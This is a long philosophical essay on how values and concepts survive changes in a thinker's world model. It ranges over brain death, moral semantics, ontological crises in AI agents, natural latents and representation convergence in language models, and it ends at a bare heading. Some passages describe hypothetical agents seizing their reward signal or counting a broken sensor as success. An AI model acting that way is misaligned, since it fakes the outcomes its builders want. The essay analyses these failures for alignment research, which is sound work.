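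Surgeons' rule against taking vital organs from the living became much more important after Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in December 1967, because hearts deteriorate quickly once they stop. In August 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. In 1981 a US presidential commission recommended a law that counts a person as dead when either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. The surgeons' rule kept its wording, but it now allowed them to remove a beating heart.

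The commission thought doctors had learned something about death. It held that a person dies when the body stops working as a whole, that the brain coordinates the body, and that a heartbeat had only ever been a sign of this coordination. If so, "living" kept its content and doctors stopped using an unreliable sign. But in 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases of bodies that had kept functioning long after brain death, one of them for more than fourteen years. Such bodies can heal wounds and even carry a pregnancy, which takes a good deal of coordination. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics accepted that the commission's argument had failed but defended the same criterion on other grounds, which makes the criterion look less like a discovery.

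Perhaps it was people's attitude that changed. The Harvard committee noted that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. A shortage of organs may be a reason to settle where to draw a line, but it isn't evidence that anyone is dead. Robert Truog and Franklin Miller have since argued that brain-dead donors are alive, that surgeons may take their organs with consent, and that medicine should drop the rule that donors must be dead. They would allow the same operations as the committee's criterion, but they change the attitude and keep the old content of "living", so someone watching an operation couldn't tell which view the surgeon held.

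Chalmers's test is to ask what a doctor in 1940 would have said about a warm patient with a beating heart and a destroyed brain. He might have answered that the patient was alive, because hearts don't beat in the dead. But he might also have remembered that a beheaded man's heart can beat briefly, and that nobody calls him alive. He probably had no settled answer. If so, "dead" partially denoted two conditions, as "mass" partially denoted two quantities, and the rule had no definite content for these patients. The rule was still definite for everyone surgeons had dealt with before ventilators, and the committee's criterion extended it to cases it hadn't covered.

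This seems the best description, but it means other people could have extended the rule differently, and some did. In 2013 doctors in California declared a girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections, and she remained legally alive there until 2018.

People who had all accepted the rule also found that they had accepted it for different reasons. Those who wanted to protect anyone who might still feel or wake up could welcome the new criterion, but those who wanted to protect the living body could not. Their values had always differed, but until ventilators arrived, both had led to the same judgment in every case.

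### The rule for "better"

"Death" and "health" name conditions of the body, and medicine can discover more about them. Words such as "better" and "ought" may get their meanings differently. Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, argues that moral terms get their meanings from their role in practical reasoning, which is reasoning that ends in an intention or an action.

Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, sets out the rule for "better". If a woman accepts that walking is, all things considered, a better thing for her to do than driving, she is committed to a conditional intention to walk rather than drive if she does either. This means that if it is rational for her to accept the judgement, it is also rational for her to have the intention, at least if the question comes up. Chrisman describes a similar rule for "ought",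 under which a woman who thinks she ought to visit her mother is committed to making the visit part of her plan.

These rules govern what follows from a moral judgement but not what leads to it. Chrisman sketches a different sort of role for "wrong" on behalf of Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral words express practical attitudes. That role would include a tendency to infer that something is wrong because it causes unnecessary suffering. If that inference helps to fix the meaning, a man who changes his mind about suffering also changes what he means by "wrong". Wedgwood's account gives "better" a very small core, in the molecularist's sense, so a man can revise every moral opinion he has and still mean the same by the word, provided he goes on forming intentions in line with his judgements.

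Wedgwood thinks the role also determines what the word refers to. "Better" refers to the relation that makes the rule work in both directions, so that one action is better than another exactly when it is correct to prefer it. People who share this rule but disagree about everything else would then still be talking about the same relation.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". Someone could decide what is "better" by tossing a coin and always form the matching intention. She would follow the rule, but her use of the word wouldn't respond to any moral fact, so it is hard to see why it should refer to one. Wedgwood can answer that there are other arguments that moral words refer to properties, and that a word's role only determines which property it refers to. Sinclair objects that two words could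 then have the same role but differ in whether they refer to anything, even though mastering one would be the same as mastering the other. Sinclair concludes that moral judgements are closer to plans or preferences than to beliefs about the world.

Wedgwood and Sinclair agree that "better" keeps its meaning when people's moral opinions change, but they classify that change differently. If a woman gives up eating meat on moral grounds, Wedgwood would say she has a new belief about a relation she was already thinking about, while Sinclair would say she has a new attitude.

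### Moral Twin Earth

The usual argument that moral words don't work like "water" is a variant of Putnam's story. It is directed against Richard Boyd's theory that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it, so that what they say with the word tends to become truer of that property over time. Boyd suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, including friendship, health and control over one's own life.

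Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" just as we do. They praise actions by calling them right, feel guilty about actions they call wrong, and usually do what they judge to be right. Suppose our use of the word responds to how much happiness an action produces, while theirs responds to whether it respects certain duties. On Boyd's theory, the two words then refer to different properties. If an Earthling says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't, both statements could be true. Most people who consider the story think the two disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996) that a realist about morality who treats "right" like a natural-kind word has become a relativist.

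In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that Boyd's theory was never open to this objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for analytic naturalists, who hold that moral words can be analysed in natural terms. Janice Dowell doubts that ordinary speakers are good judges of whether they disagree with people who speak an imaginary language.

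In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu avoids Dowell's doubt by asking for a moral judgement instead of a judgement about language. In the thought experiment, you are an astronaut who wakes in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people, and you say it is wrong. She explains that you come from one of two planets. On the first, happiness regulates moral concepts, and people approve of pushing the man. On the second, respect for persons regulates moral concepts, and people agree with you. Investigators then find that your ship came from the first planet, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. Should you conclude that pushing the man is right?

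Sinhababu thinks that learning what regulated the word "right" on your home planet would not change your moral views, and he expects readers to agree. By contrast, if you learned that XYZ regulated the word "water" there, you would accept that water is XYZ. Utilitarians may not feel this difference, so he suggests imagining a home planet where people regularly apply "right" to killing strangers. Few people would start killing strangers because they learned that they came from such a planet.

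*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024) applies the story to one person's thoughts at different times. It adapts an example of Boghossian's, in which Peter moves from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. On a causal theory, he ends up with two concepts that he expresses with "water". If he remembers water in one lake, sees "water" in another, and concludes that both lakes contain water, he makes a logical mistake that he couldn't detect by reflection. In the moral version, Simon moves between planets where different properties regulate the use of "ought". If he remembers deciding on Earth that he ought to keep his promises, and now reasons from that decision, then on the causal theory he may be combining two concepts in one argument. But he uses "ought" in the same way throughout, to deliberate, advise and criticise, and it seems natural to say that he has had one concept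 all along.

People's beliefs about water can vary while the word's reference stays the same, whereas with "ought", what people respond to varies while the connection to action stays the same. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams describes moral wrongness as having a distinctive "referential stability". The examples are fairly good evidence that role matters more for "ought" than for "water", whether or not one accepts a particular theory of that stability.

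### What a stable "ought" leaves open

If "ought" gets its meaning from its role in forming intentions, changes in physics or medicine are unlikely to alter that meaning. But the inhabitants of the two planets share the concept, and one group pushes the man off the bridge while the other doesn't. So we can predict very little about what someone will do from knowing that she has kept the concept. We can expect her to plan on doing whatever she thinks she ought to do, but that would be true whatever her values were.

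The stability can also make it too easy to count as keeping one's values. Suppose a man values doing what he ought to do above all else. He spends his youth defending his family's honour in duels and his old age working for famine relief. On Wedgwood's account, he has kept one value with the same content throughout and changed only his beliefs about what satisfies it. This is partly right, since he may say that he should have been working for famine relief from the start. But anyone who had relied on him to defend the family's honour would think his values had changed.

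Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a good person cares directly about her children, her friends and fair treatment, and not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. A mother who looked after her children solely because it was right would strike most people as cold. We can predict much more about how someone will act from these specific concerns than from a general desire to do what is right, but the specific concerns depend on concepts such as *child*, *friend* and *health*, which a new theory can affect.

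Even a permanently fixed reference wouldn't settle what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what she ought to do and what she "ought" to do in the twin sense. She still has to decide which to consult. A defender of Wedgwood would deny that there are two senses, since words with the same conceptual role have the same meaning. That would remove her choice between senses, but she would still have to find out which actions are better, and the rule for "better" wouldn't help her do so.

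### A gear that moves a piston

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a better model of the world can change what counts as the valued object, even for someone whose earlier model contained no mistake. In an online exchange, a critic offered an apparent counterexample. Suppose you want a certain gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and you then learn what the whole machine is for. Your model of the gear was already correct, so there seems to be no reason for your wish to change.

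Ngo answers that the wish depends on what you count as the same gear. As it wears down and someone repairs it, you have to decide whether it is still the one you cared about. If you learned relativity, you would find that "turning" and "minute" depend on the observer's frame of reference. Once you know that the gear moves a piston, you may start to care about whatever gear moves the piston, and not mind if someone swaps this one for a copy. You would then care about whatever fits a description rather than about a particular thing. He admits the examples are contrived, but adds that nearly everything people value, or AI systems will value, is more complex than a gear and leaves more room for such changes.

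He also gives a reason to expect the move. If a gear constantly loses and gains atoms, no clear line separates it from other gears, while "the gear that moves the piston" may be easy to define. Agents who prefer simple values that give definite answers in many situations will tend to rework their values in this direction. This tendency gives some indication of what an agent will come to value, which a stable "ought" does not.

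The critic replies that you may only have found out what you already wanted. If you always meant whichever gear moves the piston, you are like someone who wants to send money to a friend and discovers that he has the wrong account number. He corrects the number but still wants the same thing. Your answer about swapping gears may reveal a preference you already had but couldn't inspect directly, even if nobody had asked you about it before. The critic also doubts that simplicity matters so much, since people seldom stop loving a friend because he is complicated. The simplest values would be none at all, so a preference for simplicity has to be weighed against the values it would simplify.

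The critic's account fits a person who would have given the same answer about the copy before she learned what the gear did. If she would have insisted on the original gear, her value has changed. If she had no disposition either way, she had no hidden preference to discover. Ngo's account fits that case better, because she has made an indefinite value more definite, as the Harvard committee did with the rule about organs.

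## Can an artificial agent translate its goals into a new model of the world?

A person who cared about a gear and then learns what the whole machine does can look at the gear and decide whether she still cares about it, but a computer program may have only the formula in which its programmers wrote its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its formula calculates the temperature from the movements of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, the formula has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because computer scientists use "ontology" for the objects, properties and states that a model contains.

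An agent would avoid such crises if its goal concerned only its sensory signals, which stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, tries to maximise the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because an agent's builders want it to change the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to take control of the signal than to make the changes. He would rather have programmers write a utility function for a model they understand. The function would give each state in the model a number for how desirable it is, and a general procedure would then translate it into any other model the agent might adopt.

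### Four locations become five

De Blanc tested such a procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. Its sensor reports only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that location has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

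To translate the goal, de Blanc uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may match a new state with several old ones, each with some probability, and the agent then averages their utilities:

U_new(t) = Σ φ(s | t) × U_old(s),

where t is a new state and the sum covers all the old states s.

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map, from old states to new ones, so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To test a pair of maps, one can translate a location in the new model into the old model, work out the result of a move there, and translate the result back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. He applies the same test in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict about the sensor. He measures the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the direct prediction is certain, as it always is in the corridor,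 the divergence is −log p, where p is the probability of the same outcome in the prediction made through translation. The error is zero if p is 1 and infinite if p is 0.

A computer searched for good maps by making small improvements from random starting points. The best result of ten runs was this:

| New location | Matching old location | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
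| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The fit isn't perfect. If the agent moves right from the middle, the new model puts it at location 4. The detour starts from old location 2 or 3, with about equal probability, and moves to old location 3 or 4. The second map sends old location 3 to new location 4 with probability 0.715, and old location 4 to the new right end. So the detour reaches new location 4 with a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because four locations can't reproduce the behaviour of five. The goal still carries over, since only the new right end matches the old one.

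A different goal would have translated less well. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3, one step from the right end. New location 4 would then have a utility of 1 and the middle would have 0.496. The agent would still know where to go, but it is hard to say what the 0.496 means. The agent already knows how long the corridor is and where the middle is, so 0.496 isn't the probability of anything it could find out. The middle is more like one of the two quantities that Newton's "mass" partly denoted, in that old location 3 partly corresponds to it.

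### Which end is the right one?

De Blanc requires the map to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Location 4 in the old model is the place where moving right changes nothing, moving left leads to location 3, and the sensor reports the right end. The method looks for whatever behaves most similarly in the new model, so it translates each state by its role.

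De Blanc's method still relies on some labels. It treats the agent's sensors and motors as fixed, so the command "move right" and the signal for the right end are the same in both models. The roles therefore run from sensation to movement, like Block's short-arm roles.

Structure alone would not be enough, because the corridor is symmetrical. Suppose the procedure could also match the old command "left" with the new command "right", and the old signal for the left end with the new signal for the right end. It could then map new locations 1, 2, 4 and 5 to old locations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and divide the middle as before. This mirror-image map would fit exactly as well as the original, since each prediction about moving right in one model would become an equally good prediction about moving left in the other. But new location 1 would have a utility of 1, so the agent would walk to the left end and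 stay there. When the labels are fixed, the mirror-image map fails because it implies that the sensor will report the left end when the agent is at the right end. This gives the correct report a probability of zero and makes the error infinite.

Chalmers's objection to conceptual role semantics is that one can often swap the contents of symbols without changing their inferential roles. In the simple case of the corridor, such a swap would reverse what an agent does.

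Fixed sensors prevent the reversal, but they partly bring back the problem that made de Blanc reject goals about signals. Suppose the new model includes a state in which the agent is at the left end with a broken sensor that always reports the right end. In the old model, only the right end produces that report. Any map with a finite error must therefore match this state at least partly with the old right end, so the agent will count breaking its sensor as at least a partial success.

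De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the calculations become unmanageable for large models. It also doesn't cover agents that acquire new sensors or motors, because the translation depends on these staying the same.

### Carbon without indivisible atoms

Arbital, a website founded by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a more realistic example in *Ontology identification problem*. An agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond in the world is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know chemistry but no nuclear physics. In the agent's model, carbon atoms are a basic kind of object with the code 6, and its utility function counts the 6s bonded to four other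 6s.

The agent then finds evidence that atoms have parts. If its programmers allowed it to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, it has to explain the evidence within such a universe. The simplest explanation may be that a huge computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, in a world that doesn't exist. It would behave exactly like an agent that believed in nuclear physics but cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms.

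A sensible agent would instead conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons surrounded by electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" but offers no formula for it.

Even a sensible agent would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. In the old model, carbon atoms had a certain weight and formed certain bonds, and the goal did not specify which of these properties made them carbon. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to think of minds as wholes. Now that they know minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. Someone could know every fact about the chimpanzee's brain and still not have decided. A procedure like de Blanc's would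 give some answer about carbon-14, but the answer would depend on how much importance its measure of error gave to weight relative to chemical bonds, and nobody would have chosen that measure to express what matters about diamonds.

Arbital also suggests ways of finding diamonds in a new model, two of which resemble philosophers' theories of reference. The agent could look for whatever forms four bonds with similar things in the right arrangement, which is roughly Lewis's method of finding the thing that best fits a theory. Or it could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, as in the causal theory of reference. It could also ask its programmers, but if its old model describes them as made of indivisible carbon, it may not be able to find them either.

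A critic commenting on the page thinks the whole problem comes from the choice of example, because nobody would write such a goal by hand for a real agent. If the agent had learned from experience what a programmer is, it could use the same method of learning to recognise programmers under the new physics. This is a good reply to the worry that the agent will lose track of diamonds. It helps less with carbon-14, because an agent that learned from samples of ordinary carbon would have no examples to settle the matter. The critic accepts that it is hard to make agents care about things in the world, but thinks the page describes this difficulty in a strange way.

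Engineers think about an aeroplane in terms of wings rather than atoms, and a realistic agent would also have models at several levels of detail. It could face a crisis simply because it switched to a more efficient way of representing diamonds. Arbital expects such a switch to happen long before an agent discovers anything new in physics.

### Reduction and its harder relatives

Rao Pärnpuu's master's thesis in philosophy, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that ontological crises are several problems, some harder than others. The easiest are cases of reduction, in which a "bridge law" connects each old term to a new one. The molecular theory of heat provides such laws, and another example is "a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus." An agent can often learn a bridge law by collecting more observations.

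Goals are harder to translate in cases of multiple realizability, where a single kind of thing in one model corresponds to many kinds in the other. Two people who burn their hands are both in pain, although different things may be happening in their brains, and an agent with the goal of relieving pain should treat them alike. Similarly, different combinations of genes can give people blue eyes. An agent that knows about only one of these combinations won't notice that it has a problem. Pärnpuu thinks observation is sometimes enough. An agent could look at people's eyes, for example, but behaviour is a less reliable guide to pain.

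He considers incommensurable theories the hardest case. His example is the change from Newtonian to relativistic mass, and he follows Feyerabend in holding that no logical relation connects the old concepts with the new. If so, no bridge law or further observation would be enough to translate the agent's goals, and the agent would have to understand both theories.

Mass seems to be in the wrong class, though, because the difficulty is that it has two good bridge laws rather than none. An exact formula relates rest mass to relativistic mass, and either could serve as the translation of Newton's term. How much this matters depends on the goal. An agent whose goal is to fill a warehouse with as much mass as possible can ignore the difference, because the boxes aren't moving. If its goal is to maximise the mass of the particles in an accelerator, it has to know whether speeding them up counts.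 Carbon-14 raises the same sort of question, even though the bridge law for carbon is very simple.

Pärnpuu puts changes of context in a separate class. Suppose an agent drives people to work in order to help a town's economy, and then learns how large the universe is. Its concepts of driving and working haven't changed, but the benefit is almost nothing if it measures it on a cosmic scale. The agent should probably leave the new information out of its goal.

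### When two models must share a concept

De Blanc's method finds the best match between two models, but the best match may be poor. Some recent mathematical work is about when a good match must exist. In *Math for AI Safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) asks mathematicians whether the internal variables of two models that make identical predictions must be translatable into each other, or whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express. Levine names two theories, natural latents and condensation, as first answers.

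In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, with different models of the same world. A latent variable, or "latent", is something unobserved that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose a printer produces two copies of a page, each with its own random smudges. The copies resemble each other because they have the same text, so Alice uses the text as her latent. Bob might use the text too, or the text plus the name of its author.

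The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and that their models give the same probabilities for every combination of the two. In the example, the parts are the two copies. The theorem also assumes that someone who knew either agent's latent could learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. The text satisfies it because the smudges on one copy give no information about the smudges on the other.

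Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies a condition called redundancy, meaning that she can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone, just as she can read the text from either copy. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

Bob's latent explains everything that connects the two copies, so it must determine whatever they have in common, including the text. Conversely, Bob could use the entire first copy, smudges included, as his latent, or the entire second copy. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can work it out from either copy. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling.

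Real cases are nearly always approximate, and the theorem allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most of the flips in each batch were heads. The two results nearly always agree. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. It follows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

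One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is temperature, which de Blanc's agent was supposed to control. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once you know the temperature, learning how the molecules move in one portion gives you almost no further information about how they move in a distant portion. So temperature is approximately a natural latent. De Blanc's agent could in principle recover it from a quantum model, provided that model makes the same predictions about those portions of gas and accounts for how they are related. The example also counts against Feyerabend's view that the old concept of temperature has no counterpart in a later theory.

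However, an agent usually replaces a model because some of its predictions were wrong, and the guarantee covers only the parts of the world about which both models make the same predictions. De Blanc's two corridor models predict different numbers of moves for walking from one end to the other, so the theorem doesn't apply to that walk. A diamond made entirely of carbon-14 would be about a sixth heavier than the old chemical model predicts, so the guarantee doesn't cover it either. The theorem also doesn't give Alice a way to find the function that translates Bob's latent into hers.

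In many cases there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some feature can be worked out from either part alone and nothing else connects the two parts. How well a woman sleeps and how strong she is are related, but neither is enough to determine her health. Combining many observations into two large groups may help, as Wentworth and Lorell do with 1,000 rolls of a biased die, because 500 rolls give a much better estimate of the bias than one does. Signs of health could be grouped the same way. But this works only as long as the two groups agree, and they might not for someone with a long and feeble old age.

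Researchers are still working out the basic theory. Under a looser definition, Alice can't calculate her latent from the observations, but each of the three variables (the latent and the two observed parts) explains everything that connects the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argues that wherever a latent of this looser kind exists, one that can be calculated also exists. The original proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. The result is useful in practice because the looser kind is easier to look for in data.

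### Notebooks at an information desk

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observations, but most concepts apply to some things and not others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks tagged with the questions each one helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

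Suppose visitors ask how whales breathe and how seals breathe. Each answer takes 15 pages, but ten of those pages are about lungs and are the same in both.

| Notebooks | Pages fetched for whales | Pages fetched for seals | Pages fetched for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One on whales and one on seals | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A single notebook | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One on lungs, one on whales, one on seals | 15 | 15 | 20 |

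The last arrangement is the best possible, whatever the visitor asks. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. A perfect condensation of this information requires a separate notebook on lungs, so anyone who achieves one will end up with something like the concept of lungs. In the mathematical version, latents replace the notebooks, and entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, replaces the number of pages.

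*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) sets out what a perfect condensation requires. One must be able to work out each latent from any single answer it contributes to, as one could learn about lungs from the answer about either whales or seals. Once the more general latents are known, the more specific ones must be independent of each other in the way a diagram of their connections specifies. The latents that contribute to an answer must also be enough to reconstruct it.

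Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions must correspond. Each agent's version of a latent, taken together with all the more general latents above it, is a function of the other agent's version. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one notebook contains everything that the answers have in common. Eisenstat also proved a theorem for nearly perfect condensations, where some of the information in one agent's concept may be spread over neighbouring concepts in the other's. *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner's 2026 introduction, summarises the claim as roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are.

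That answer depends on the choice of questions, and Demski points out that anyone who divides the world into separate questions has already imposed some concepts on it. Two agents must share the questions before the theorem can show that they share anything else, just as de Blanc's agent needed the same sensors and motors in both models. Some data can't be condensed even approximately. The theory also counts the effort of fetching information but not the effort of reasoning with it, which would matter a great deal to a real agent.

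In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat discusses cases in which two models' concepts don't match one to one. One is a random walk, which moves a step up or down at each moment. One model might describe the path by its position at certain moments, and another by its position at different moments. No variable in the first model is the same as any in the second, but a few of the second model's variables are enough to estimate each of the first's well. Eisenstat expects something similar in pictures, where the shape of a tree and the shapes of its branches aren't neatly separable. His clearest example of one-to-one matching uses the sums of dice rolls, and he admits that it is artificial.

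An agent can keep its goal even if no single concept in its new model means the same as the old concept used to state the goal. If three or four new concepts together determine the old one, the agent can restate the goal as a formula that contains them all.

Machine learning researchers have also studied what kind of data allows a system to identify hidden concepts in the first place. Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that a system can do this if the classes of things in the data are diverse enough, without any assumption about the type of concept. If every animal with lungs in a collection of pictures also gives milk, a system can't separate the two concepts using those pictures. Adding birds, which have lungs but don't give milk, would make this possible. Medical records from before ventilators had the same defect, because the heart and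 the brain had always stopped together. An agent that learned from those records to keep patients alive could not have told whether it was supposed to protect the heart or the brain.

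## Do value concepts in language models keep their roles during training?

Like the agent that learned from medical records, language models learn from what people have written. Developers first train these neural networks to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Then, in post-training, they teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions, often with particular values in mind. Both stages change the network's internal numbers, so either could change the roles of concepts such as *fair* and *harm*. This assumes that a language model has concepts with roles, which philosophers dispute.

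### The octopus and the postage stamp

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people. It can use "coconut" in a sentence but can't pick out a coconut. They conclude that a system can't acquire meanings from text alone.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that most words don't get their meaning from reference. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps, so nobody has considered everything that could be a stamp. People instead know a stamp's role, which is roughly that you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill count this as a strength of conceptual role semantics,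 but it is also an example of how a change in one concept spreads to others, which the instability argument relies on.

If they are right, we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its design or training data. They think a model can learn many of the right relations from text because human thought produced the text, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements. For example, models trained only on text recover much of the arrangement of colours.

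Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity between vectors, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. But a conceptual role also includes what a thinker infers and decides. In Grindrod and colleagues' word models, for instance, "can" is close to "must" but doesn't imply it. So a model's vectors might be arranged much like a person's concepts even if the model drew different inferences. Piantadosi and Hill also cite success at reasoning problems, which is better evidence of a conceptual role.

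Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, prefer Brandom's version of the theory. Because it appeals to social norms instead of mental states, they can leave open whether a model has intentions. They find such norms in a common form of post-training, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people would rank highly. These norms are looser than Brandom's, because his speakers hold one another to the consequences of what they say, whereas someone ranking answers may prefer one just because it is more polite.

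### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no such intention because it only predicts strings of characters. They add that it represents "bat" by the same vector in both senses. This is true of the initial vector, but current models then adjust each word's vector to its context, as Arai and Tsugawa explain.

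In reply to conceptual role semantics, Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a model may follow the usual rules for "and". But an AND-gate, an electronic component that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, has the same structure and doesn't have the concept *and*. They conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins already have meanings.

A conceptual role theorist can answer that those sentences get their meanings from roles too. The gate has one rule and two inputs, while a model's "and" joins sentences about whales and lungs that have many connections of their own. This answers the AND-gate example well, but it doesn't explain how the whole system comes to be about our world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers wrote texts with the same statistics as ours,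 a model trained on those texts would have the same internal numbers. People writing about a different subject are unlikely to produce such texts, but the example makes the same point as Chalmers's swapped symbols. A two-factor theorist such as Block would accept that point and explain reference by something other than conceptual role.

Researchers can study whether a model's values are stable without settling whether its words strictly mean anything. If post-training changes which arrangements the model classifies as unfair, or what it recommends doing about them, that matters to its users either way.

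### Who is near whom

A value stated in one model's terms would be easier to find in another model if separately trained models learned the same relations among concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the original trend was limited to one measure of similarity, and that researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging to.

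In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested the hypothesis on 204 pairs of one language model and one vision model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. They found that common measures favour large networks. Longer vectors raise some similarity scores even for unrelated networks. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so networks with more layers offer more chances of a good match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, found the best-matching layers again, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled captions produced.

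After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement mostly lost their trend. On one of them, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But it stayed at about 0.85 on a measure of nearest neighbours. That measure takes the ten captions closest to a given caption in the language model and the ten pictures closest to its picture in the vision model, and counts how many of those captions and pictures are matching pairs. Unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred. So more capable language models agreed more with vision models about which items were close together, but not about how close those items were.

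In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. For each model in the same 204 pairs, they computed the shortest set of links connecting all 1,024 items, then counted the links that the two models in each pair shared. The overlap was greater than chance for every pair and generally rose with model size.

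They then reduced the credit for a shared link if its length differed between the models. The table shows how much credit a link gets if it is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other, and how much of the original agreement remained.

| Test | Credit for a link 10 per cent longer | Agreement remaining, neighbours | Agreement remaining, links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
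| Moderate | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Strict | almost none | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any such requirement lowers the scores. It is more telling that stricter requirements also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more.

This counts against using Laakso and Cottrell's method to show that models share concepts, because the method compares distances. Large models do better by the looser standard of sharing neighbours. But the items were pictures and captions, not value concepts. A model might also place *fair* near *just* and *equal* regardless of what inferences it draws from the claim that something is fair.

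### Translating without a dictionary

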